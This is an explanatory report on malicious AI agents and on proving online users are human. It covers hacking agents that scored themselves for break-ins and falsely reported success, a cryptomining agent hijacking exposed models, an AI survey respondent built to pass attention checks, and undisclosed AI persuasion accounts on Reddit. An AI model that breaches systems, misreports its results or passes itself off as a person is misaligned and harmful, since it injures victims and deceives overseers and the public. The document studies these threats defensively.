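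The number of messages a person sends is a poor measure of how much they steered an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator also claimed to have sent only a few words at a time, but had asked for help with scientific software, while the Snowball operator had specified the crime in advance and chosen the victims. Anna Pham, Malbear's founder, said the agent was not rogue and had done exactly what its operator set it up to do, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*.

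Știrile ProTV also reports that the instructions presented the work as a game. The agent awarded itself up to 50 points for getting into a server and 2,000 for getting into a security platform, and it had 3,725 points when Pham found it. The victims could not have learned about the scoring from their own logs.

The transcripts don't show what the operator wanted the data for. Medical and billing records could be useful to a thief, a blackmailer or an intelligence service. Malbear thought the activity was consistent with an operator of Chinese origin but did not link it to a government.

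How much the agent achieved is also uncertain. In its reports, the agent claimed access to subscribers' billing records and to what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear did not say whether it had checked these claims with any victim, or whether the agent had breached all 13 organisations.

*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security firm Hunt.io, describes agents that recorded a successful break-in without evidence. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the system kept assigning work based on the original claim. An agent's private report to its operator is good evidence of what the agent was trying to do, because it has little reason to disguise its task there. But the report can be wrong about whether the agent succeeded, so claims of success need to be checked separately.

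### The cryptomining agent

Fadilpašić's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, published on 26 October 2026, described a malicious agent that searched for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents for cryptomining (using computers to earn cryptocurrency). The purpose of mining is clearer than that of most conduct, since there is little reason to do it except for money.

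It does not reveal who gets the money or how closely anyone directed the agent. The agent might be mining for a criminal who operates it, or it might be a sovereign agent mining to pay for its own servers. If a criminal sent it to mine, the headline is wrong to call it rogue, because it was following instructions. Payments from the account that received the coins might help distinguish the two cases, since a person will eventually want to spend the money on something other than computing.

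An agent that uses other people's models can run without paying for them or having its own vendor account. TechRadar reports that Google's security firm Mandiant dealt with several cases in 2026 in which criminals ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day on victims' accounts.

### The November 2026 outages

People can also suspect an AI agent when none is involved. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed contact in technology thought "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible.

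Mullin did not really endorse the idea. He said he was 98% certain the incidents were not cyberattacks, and he described them as unrelated. The FAA's disruption was later linked to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a network capacity problem. IBTimes UK gives no separate cause for United's trouble. Neither officials nor the companies have reported any evidence of malicious AI activity.

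A company might rather admit to a bug than an intrusion, so its explanation is not conclusive. But the three reported causes are specific faults that engineers and regulators can check, and they are all different. The attributions of other incidents to AI agents rest on records such as messages, transcripts or network addresses, and nobody has produced similar records for the outages.

Several failures close together can look like the work of one attacker, but they also happen by chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 organisations are large enough for their outages to make national news, and that each has one such outage every two years. That makes 25 a year, or an average *λ* of about 2.08 a month. If the outages are independent, the chance of four or more in a given month is

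1 − e<sup>−*λ*</sup>(1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2 + *λ*³/6) ≈ 0.16.

On these numbers, a month that bad would happen about twice a year even with no common cause. It would happen more often if many of the organisations relied on the same suppliers, because one supplier's fault could affect several at once.

The idea of a hidden superintelligence is also very hard to test. If it were skilled enough to leave no trace, an outage it had caused would look just like a router fault, so an ordinary-looking outage cannot be evidence for or against it. Anyone who believed in it would have to rely on how likely such an AI was to begin with, and might hunt for an intruder when the time would be better spent fixing how staff install routers.

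### How the known cases came to light

Like exploit_agent and Operation Snowball, several other cases came to light through exposed files. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server from which an operator had used Claude Code and OpenClaw to help break into more than 900 targets. The files showed the operator sorting through the results and checking the stolen data. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) also draws on a directory left open on a staging server. CloudSEK's *AI Agent Driven Offensive Operation Crypto Wallet Credential Compromise* describes an operator who directed a fleet of agents over Telegram and had left an entire home directory exposed.

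In these cases investigators could read instructions, logs or lists of targets, so they had to infer much less from the agents' behavior. MJ Rathbun's purpose became clearer because its operator chose to speak. Without that account, the public would have had only the agent's posts and activity record, which fit several explanations.

The known cases are probably not typical, because so much of the evidence comes from operators' mistakes. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 operators are careless, and that investigators discover 30% of the careless ones but only 1% of the rest. They would know of 30 careless operators and nine careful ones, so about 77% of the known operators would be careless, compared with 10% of all operators. These figures are invented, but the bias will be in the same direction whenever carelessness makes discovery more likely. The known cases are therefore poor evidence that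 most people who run malicious agents leave their servers open, or that careful operators have the same aims as careless ones.

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described an operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who used an agent built on a DeepSeek model. CybersecAsia reports that the operator had disabled logging and hidden behind intermediary servers, but the agent accidentally published its own working directory, which contained access keys, target lists and session logs.

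Those files also recorded the agent's failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that all three break-ins the agent attempted by itself failed, while the operator had some success by hand. Google expects agents like these to become stealthier. If they also stop exposing their operators' files, investigators will lose one of their best sources of evidence about what such agents are for.

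## Experiments on telling people from AI

Investigators who find an operator's files can often tell from them whether a person or an AI wrote a message, but most people have only the message. Experiments since 2025 suggest that people are bad at telling the difference from text alone, and that software does better but still makes serious mistakes.

### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in 2025 that a modern AI model had passed this test, and the journal PNAS published their work in May 2026. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online panel. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, knowing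 that one was an AI, and then picked the one that seemed human.

*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports how often judges in Turing test games picked the AI, including in a replication where 205 new people took part in 15-minute games. In some games, the model was told only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In others, it was also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang.

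| Model | No persona, 5 minutes | Persona, 5 minutes | Replication, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% | 56% (persona) |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% (persona) |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | not applicable | 17% |

Judges identified GPT-4.5 with a persona much less often than the 50% expected from random guessing, so they must have been noticing real differences and drawing the wrong conclusion from them. They tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person. Bergen explained in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by showing how much they knew.

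Since the models did badly without a persona, Bergen thought they might be able to appear human without being able to work out how. A test in Finland casts some doubt on this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same game description as the human players and asked it to write its own role instructions. They expected it to fail because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

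Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 chose the AI and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen score this with an identification ratio, which is 1 if every judge is right and 0 at chance:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03.

The model counted as passing because the result did not differ significantly from zero. But with so few judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.36, so Finnish judges might still have a modest ability to spot the AI.

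The judges' accuracy varied with the reasons they gave. When they cited language, such as slang or a missing comma, the ratio was −0.35, meaning they were wrong much more often than right. It was 0.14 when they cited memories, feelings and tastes, and 0.29 when they probed for known limits of language models, though the last result could be due to chance. Advice to look out for stiff, overly correct writing may therefore make people worse at recognising an AI.

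People seem to do better with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45%.

All these judges knew that an AI might be present. The maintainer who hears from rowan-k has no such warning, and she can't compare the answers with a second person's replies to the same questions. But she has a week of messages, their timing and the age of the account, none of which the Turing test judges had.

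### Text detectors and CAPTCHAs

Software has done better than people at judging the same conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's experiments and asked which chat in each pair involved two people. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78%, and the original human judges 55%. When the AI had a persona, human accuracy fell from 69% to 40% and Opus's from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's hardly changed.

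GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and changing the model's character apparently does little to disguise them. But when the AI was ELIZA, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while Opus was right every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more a detector of language models than of AI in general.

In practice, moderators aren't given two conversations and told that exactly one involves an AI. GPTZero's accuracy dropped to 77% when it had to classify single conversations. The benchmark also uses AI models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might be harder to detect.

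AI-text detectors work better on longer texts. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several in 2025 and found that the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. Two years earlier, researchers at Stanford had found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Even when a detector correctly identifies AI-written text, a person may have posted it.

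A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to admit people and stop programs. In Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark of 20 types of puzzle, people solved 93% and the best AI agent solved 40%. Later that year, the company Roundtable tested agents on a widely used Google CAPTCHA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. These models are at least a year old, so current agents probably do better.

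An agent that solves only 40% of the puzzles will usually get through if a site allows repeated attempts. With five independent tries, it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. People fail 7% of the puzzles and then have to try again or give up.

### An AI that answers surveys

Researchers who run online surveys have long used trick questions to catch careless people and simple bots. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent to see whether it could pass them. Each time, he gave it an age, income, education and political party, along with a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, such as questions that state which option to choose.

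Westwood also tried tasks that most people cannot do but a language model can, such as reciting the US Constitution. The AI declined 97.7% of these. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It was less convincing on US state capitals, naming 75% correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high.

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. These polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. At that size, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other side would reverse it. So few answers would be enough mostly because the leads were so small, and 17 human fraudsters could do the same. AI makes the fraud cheaper, because by his estimate it costs about five cents to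 have AI complete a survey that pays $1.50.

The AI could also often guess what a study was about. In a copy of a well-known experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack democracies, it guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. Its answers showed an effect 22 percentage points larger than the original study found in people. This AI would therefore exaggerate a real effect, unlike careless respondents, who usually hide one by adding noise.

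Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey is much easier than staying on a survey company's panel, where an agent would have to get an account, build up a credible history and get past checks that compare it with other members. Westwood's method supports their objection. To save time, he generated most of the answers without the part of the system that enters them into a survey website, so the 99.8% measures the quality of the answers, not the agent's ability to avoid detection. He demonstrated the whole process separately, and he acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts that panels then select.

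The critics complain that Westwood withheld his code, which is only partly fair, since he published the code that generates the answers but not the scripts that submit them. PNAS rejected the critics' reply in May 2026. One of the critics works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

Prolific also paid for a study of how common the problem is. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In an earlier trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. But those 125 came from only five AI systems, so a new agent built to hide might get through. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate,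 pointed out that outsiders cannot test the detector.

The flagged answers were also poor, while chatbots that took the survey for comparison did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, therefore thinks most of the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a less reassuring preprint by Zhang and colleagues. Verified humans failed its AI-detection tests about 2% of the time, while the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If AI agents always fail and people fail 2% of the time, about 4% of the Prolific respondents were agents, since (0.06 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.04. If agents fail only half the time, the figure is about 8%. Both estimates attribute the higher failure rate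 entirely to AI, although ordinary panel members may be less careful than the verified group.

People have mistaken human survey respondents for bots. In 2022 two researchers concluded that fewer than 3% of the answers to their survey on Mechanical Turk came from humans. Between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, studied Mechanical Turk accounts that had a record of poor answers. In one test, 96% of the people behind these accounts used the Indian English names for pictured objects such as an eggplant. His team then interviewed such respondents on video and found people who spoke little English and wanted the money.

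### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, to tailor the reply to them.

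The researchers claimed in a draft paper that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no member had voiced a suspicion that an AI wrote them. The first claim never went through peer review. Members also award deltas publicly, on a forum where they have volunteered to be persuaded, so a delta doesn't establish that anyone's opinion changed for long. The researchers read every comment before posting it, so the accounts were not independent agents.

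Reddit said it had detected many of the fake accounts. A platform can see logins and network addresses, so it may catch accounts that look convincing to readers.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and condemned it for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and for manipulating people without their consent, using invented trauma. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

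The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. Asking would certainly have changed how people responded, but the researchers could have measured persuasion among volunteers, with less realism and without deceiving people about sexual violence.

### Malicious AI swarms

The Zurich accounts tried to persuade one person at a time. In their paper on malicious AI swarms, which *Science* published in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues are more concerned about many accounts that seem to agree. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

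1. The agents keep persistent identities and memories.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to people's replies and to the platform.
4. They need little human oversight.
5. They operate across several platforms.

Their main argument is that a false consensus does more harm than any single false message, because people take what others seem to believe as evidence. Suppose a voter thinks that a stranger is 1.5 times as likely to praise a candidate who is honest as one who is not. Praise from ten independent strangers should then multiply the odds that the candidate is honest by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If one operator wrote all ten comments, together they should count for no more than one. A voter who cannot tell the difference will be far too confident that the candidate is honest, even if the comments contain no false statements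 for a fact-checker to correct.

Schroeder and colleagues explain how a swarm could mislead people, but they did not test a working swarm on real communities. They also suggest that swarms could harass critics out of public life, flood the web with text that distorts future AI models, and make people distrust online discussion altogether. These warnings are also untested at that scale, and they accept that the outcome is not predetermined.

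Real influence campaigns that use AI have often reached few people. The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, allegedly run from China, that OpenAI banned in June 2026. The groups used ChatGPT to write comments and make cartoons about data centres and American tariffs. OpenAI gave both the lowest rating on its scale for reach, meaning their material had not spread meaningfully beyond their own accounts. People wrote the prompts, so these campaigns were not swarms in the full sense.

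In November 2026 Google reported on a platform built to run more than 100,000 accounts, but cautioned that this did not establish what effect the accounts had. Many of them might be inactive, blocked, or interacting mainly with one another, and a few well-placed accounts could have more influence than all the rest.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a platform with one million accounts has a detector that catches 95% of AI accounts and wrongly flags 1% of people. How much the platform can trust a flag depends on how many of its accounts are AI.

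| Share of accounts that are AI | AI accounts flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 19,000 of 20,000 | 9,800 of 980,000 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 950 of 1,000 | 9,990 of 999,000 | 9% |

The detector has the same error rates in both rows. When AI accounts are rare, the small error rate applies to a huge number of people, so wrong flags outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. With these error rates, half the flags are correct when about 1% of accounts are AI.

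If a platform acted only on accounts that two such detectors both flagged, and the detectors' errors were independent, about 90% of the flags would be right even in the lower row. In practice, both detectors are likely to misclassify the same people, such as those who write in a second language or use a translation program.

No platform knows in advance what share of its accounts are run by AI, and the number of flagged accounts is an unreliable guide to that share. In the lower row, the detector would flag 10,940 accounts. A platform that reported all of them as AI would overstate the true number almost elevenfold.

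### Surveys, consultations, moderation and volunteer projects

The harm from these errors depends on what happens to a flagged account. A pollster can discard 1% of honest answers with little effect on the results if the errors are spread evenly across the population. But if they mostly affect immigrants or people with little schooling, the poll will underrepresent those groups. Westwood similarly warns that difficult trick questions could screen out real people as well as AI. He would prefer that researchers recruit people by postal address or through carefully vetted panels, and ask survey companies how they verify their members.

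Discarding a comment is harder to justify in a public consultation, where a citizen may have a right to be heard. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he tested could not reliably tell them from real ones. He then told the officials, who withdrew them. An agency can limit the damage by weighing the arguments in comments rather than counting their supporters, but it then learns less about how common each view is.

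The main burden on moderators is time. If it takes five minutes to check an account by hand, the 10,940 flags in the lower row would take more than 900 hours, most of it spent on innocent people. It makes sense to respond to a flag with a mild measure, such as limiting how often the account can post, and to ban the account only after finding other evidence.

A volunteer project can judge a contribution on its quality, but someone still has to read it. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that hundreds of supposed demonstrations of two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared after the flaws were fixed on 21 October. AI probably wrote them, and security specialists had to check or reject them while also looking for real attacks. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped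 paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones, many written with AI. This removed a reason to send bad reports, whether people or AI wrote them.

### Should platforms detect AI or harm?

Some critics think platforms should look for harmful conduct and ignore whether an AI is behind it. Fraud, harassment and spam do the same damage when a person is responsible, as Litman's survey respondents illustrate. A platform can usually see what an account did, but it has to guess whether an AI runs it. Many AI accounts are also harmless, such as one that books a table for someone who finds websites hard to use.

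This objection is a good one when the act itself does the damage, as with malicious code. It works badly for surveys, which are supposed to record what people think, because an AI can answer politely and consistently and still ruin the data. A similar problem arises on a dating site or in a support group, where members have come to talk to other people.

Swarms are difficult for either approach. One operator could deceive people by posing as thousands of users, even if every account is courteous, accurate and within the rules. A platform that checks each account's conduct separately would find nothing wrong. It could look for accounts that act together, or ask users for a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person.

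## Proving that a user is a person

A platform that can't recognise AI from an account's messages can ask its users to prove that they are people. This needs a good justification because it burdens every honest user to keep other accounts out, whereas a detector affects only the minority of honest users it flags by mistake.

### Dennett's case against counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, writing in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, compared AIs that pass for people to forged money and wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them on. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his claim that they are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", able to destroy economies and human freedom.

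Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, quotes the political part of the argument. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Anyone who can produce convincing counterfeit people at will can direct citizens' attention and exploit their fears, and distracted, confused citizens cannot give informed consent. Like Schroeder and colleagues' worry about a false consensus, the argument works even if the counterfeit people never say anything false.

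Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist. Dennett's superlative is hard to defend in a world with nuclear weapons, but his point about consent does not depend on it. His remedy is weaker. He wanted AI companies to watermark their output so that phones and computers could warn people about fakes, but someone who runs an open-weight model can remove the code that adds the watermark.

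### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed marking real people instead of fake ones, as Dennett had wanted, because this doesn't require cooperation from those who run the AIs. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and a number of digital-rights and identity groups. They think AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and their scheme relies on both limits.

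It works in four steps. The details of the secret number below follow one common design, and others are possible.

1. **Enrolment.** A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and have not enrolled before. Their phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it. The issuer notes that this person has received a credential, but not which one.
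2. **Proof.** When a website asks for evidence, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the phone holds a secret signed by the issuer, without revealing the secret or the signature.
3. **Pseudonym.** The phone also sends a pseudonym that is different for every site but always the same for one site.
4. **Renewal.** The credential expires after a while, or the holder has to confirm that they still control it.

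The third step stops one person from opening many accounts. Let *k* be the secret number and *s* the name of the site. The phone computes the pseudonym

*N* = *F*(*k*, *s*),

where *F* is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know *k*. If the holder tries to sign up twice, the site receives the same *N* both times and can refuse. A second site receives an unrelated number, so the two sites can't tell that they share a user. The proof shows that the phone computed *N* from a properly signed secret, which prevents the holder from inventing a new one. If a site bans *N*, the holder can't come back with the same credential. A site that wants to allow three accounts per person can include a counter from 1 to 3 in the calculation.

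If the mathematics and the software are sound, nobody can forge a credential without the issuer's signing key, and the issuer and the websites cannot use the credential to link a person's accounts, even if they pool their records.

The cryptography does not guarantee that the issuer did its job. A corrupt issuer could sign 10,000 secrets for people who don't exist, and all of them would pass. Websites can still track visitors in the usual ways, for instance by recognising their browsers. The proof shows only that a phone holds a valid secret, not who is using the phone.

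Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation decides who counts as a person. But one person can then get a credential from each issuer. If a site accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can open 15 accounts, which is still far fewer than the thousands that a swarm might use.

### Documents, vouching and biometrics

The simplest way for an issuer to check that an applicant is new is to use official documents, since governments already try to give each person only one passport or tax number. The chip in a modern passport contains signed data that software can check, whereas AI can easily fake a photo of a driving licence. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite.

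Governments are also building digital wallets that could hold such credentials, though at different speeds. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters*, Italy opened its wallet to the public in November 2026, while Czechia expects its own by the end of 2027, about a year after the European Union's deadline. To serve as a personhood credential, a wallet that holds a driving licence must also let the holder prove that they are a person without giving their name.

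A second method is vouching, in which existing members confirm that they know a newcomer. This needs no documents or scans, but someone with two separate circles of friends might obtain two credentials. Vouching systems have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with a video of the applicant, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

The third method is biometrics, which measures a part of the body such as the iris or a fingerprint. Nearly everyone has one to measure. But it is much harder to check that someone has never enrolled than to unlock a phone, because the system has to compare the applicant with everybody already enrolled. If *f* is the chance that two different people match by mistake and *n* is the number enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a new applicant is

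1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 18 million people enrolled and an error rate of one in a million, each applicant would match about 18 strangers on average, so the system would reject almost everyone. At an error rate of one in a billion, it would wrongly reject about 1.8% of applicants. It would need an error rate of about one in a trillion to enrol all eight billion people while wrongly rejecting fewer than 1% of applicants.

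Spain's data protection authority considers this comparison with everyone riskier than checking a person against a single record, according to Biometric Update's *Making digital identity work takes more than technology*.

### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, is by far the largest project of this kind. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind it. People enrol by looking into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their irises.

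World's published totals are hard to compare because they don't all count the same thing. In January 2025 it announced 10 million "verified humans". That April it claimed 26.1 million World IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million of the holders had scanned their eyes at an Orb. A year later the company reported about 17.9 million sign-ups, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). This is lower than the earlier total of IDs, so it probably counts only people who had scanned their eyes. If so, the number grew by about 45% in a year but was still only about 0.2% of the world's population. Roughly 1.1 million of these users were in North America, so a large American website that required an Orb scan would lose nearly all of its users.

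Regulators have slowed World down in several countries. In January 2026 Tools for Humanity wrote to Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (2026), about changes to its operations there. On 13 February, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, the authority warned that the iris scans could violate European data protection law. PPC Land notes that the warning was a preventive measure, not a finding that the company had broken the law. The company still postponed the relaunch.

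In October 2025, Colombia's regulator ordered World to close permanently and delete the sensitive data it had collected, less than two months after World opened its largest shop yet in Bogotá, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. The regulator rejected the companies' appeal on 18 June 2026, which made the order final. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) reports that the ruling binds any foreign firm that processes Colombians' data.

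Deletion is difficult for any system that promises one credential per person, because an issuer that erases every trace of a former member can't recognise that person if they apply again. Adler and colleagues suggest giving users a right to be forgotten, but acknowledge that an issuer will struggle to enforce its one-per-person limit if it replaces credentials too easily.

### What platforms have done

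Detection can fail to protect a new platform, as it did at the link-sharing site Digg. Digg opened a relaunched version to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed it two months later. Spammers arrived within hours, and automated accounts manipulated posts, comments and votes. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and hired outside firms to help, but could not restore trust in the site, Chowdhry reports in *Digg*.

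Digg's statement, quoted in disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026), blamed the failure on both bots and people's loyalty to the sites they already used. Digg did not publish figures showing how many of the accounts were AI agents and how many were simple scripts.

Reddit chose to ask for proof only from suspicious accounts. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for permitted bots and what PPC Land (2026) calls "selective human verification measures". Unusually fast posting, for example, can trigger a check, and an account that fails may face restrictions. Reddit was already removing about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts and labels legitimate automated* (2026).

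Huffman said the aim was to confirm that there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is". Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots* reports that World ID is among the options and that Reddit would rather not use government documents, though some countries' age-verification laws may require them. For now, Reddit relies on Face ID and passkeys (login keys stored on a device). Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* reports Huffman's argument that these get "pretty far" because somebody has to touch or look at the device. But one person can look at the same phone for 50 accounts, so these checks can stop a fully automatic agent without limiting how many accounts a determined operator has.

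Elon Musk gave the fight against bots as one reason for introducing paid subscriptions on X. The platform also requires a unique phone number from people who want to write Community Notes, which add context to other users' posts. Adler and colleagues object that fees burden poorer users most and do little to stop profitable abuse, and that people can obtain phone numbers in bulk.

Tinder offers an optional profile badge to users who have visited an Orb. It tested the badge in Japan and extended it to the United States and other markets in April 2026, according to Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder*. World also launched Concert Kit that month, which lets artists reserve tickets for verified people. Ticket sales suit a personhood credential unusually well, because the seller mainly wants to limit how many tickets each buyer gets.

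| Check | What passing it shows | How one operator could still run many accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face ID or passkey | Somebody was at the device | Approve every account in person |
| Payment or phone number | Somebody had the money or the number | Buy more subscriptions or numbers |
| Iris-based World ID | A distinct person enrolled | Rent other people's credentials |

None of these companies has published a before-and-after measurement of how many AI accounts its checks kept out. Fortune (2026) reports that ticketing companies, banks and retailers also want protection from bots and fake identities, and that Reddit's chief operating officer thinks some form of proof that users are people may become inevitable.

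In October 2026 World launched a set of tools for banking and finance. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the partners World named included investment firms such as Bain Capital and VanEck but no banks, and that two of the partners had taken part in a sale of World's cryptocurrency tokens. The partners' support is therefore weak evidence that banks want the tools.

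### Lending and selling a credential

The main weakness of personhood credentials is that a holder can give theirs to an agent. Someone might verify a dating profile and then let an AI write all the messages. Adler and colleagues accept this and argue that limiting the number of profiles per person still helps, because a fraudster with one profile will find fewer victims than a fraudster with hundreds. They also warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts for money and then hand them over to bots. Similarly, bot operators can already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA.

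How well the limit works depends on what an account is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that renting a credential costs $20 a month. A spam account that earns $2 a month would no longer be worth running, but a romance fraud that brings in $500 a month would lose little of its income. A political campaign with 10,000 accounts would have to pay $200,000 a month and recruit 10,000 people, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

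Online surveys would remain profitable. On Westwood's figures, an AI makes about $1.45 per survey, so 14 surveys would pay for a month's rental.

Issuers can make lending a credential less convenient. DL News describes World ID as non-transferable. World ID's highest level of verification compares a new selfie with the record from the Orb, according to UA.News' *Zoom and financial companies to add World ID verification*. This makes it harder to sell a credential outright, because the buyer needs the original holder's face for each check. The holder can still pass a check and then let an agent type. A site could ask for a selfie before every message, but few people would put up with that.

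Lending proof of personhood is sometimes legitimate. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* describes a World product that lets people attach their own proof to an AI that acts for them. A platform that wants to forbid agents would have to detect them in some other way, for instance by noticing that a verified user is active day and night.

### Privacy, exclusion, power and anonymity

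People whose iris data is stolen can't change their irises the way they would change a password. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, replies that its protocol is open source and can be audited, and the company says it keeps no central database of people. These are good design choices, but it is difficult to verify that a particular scanner has no hidden way to copy data. A better answer to the privacy objection is that personhood credentials don't need biometrics. An issuer could avoid the problem by relying on passports, though this would exclude people who don't have one.

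Whether a credential excludes people depends partly on how sites use it. If people need one to apply for a benefit or contact a hospital, refugees and older people could lose access to things they depend on. Adler and colleagues would prefer sites to use credentials for optional extras and offer another route to vital services. They also point out that platforms that distrust every stranger will exclude people too. In one of their examples, a credential would help a man who lost his voice and now speaks through an AI one, because companies block his calls as suspected scams.

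An issuer could also misuse its power. A hostile government might deny credentials to dissidents, and a private issuer might favour its business partners. World adds a conflict of interest, because Altman co-founded the company behind it and also runs OpenAI, whose products make proof of personhood more necessary. *Personhood credentials*, two of whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, discloses the connection and states that it does not endorse World ID. Having several issuers reduces the danger, but only if websites accept more than one. A site that wants the strictest limit on accounts has a reason to accept just one.

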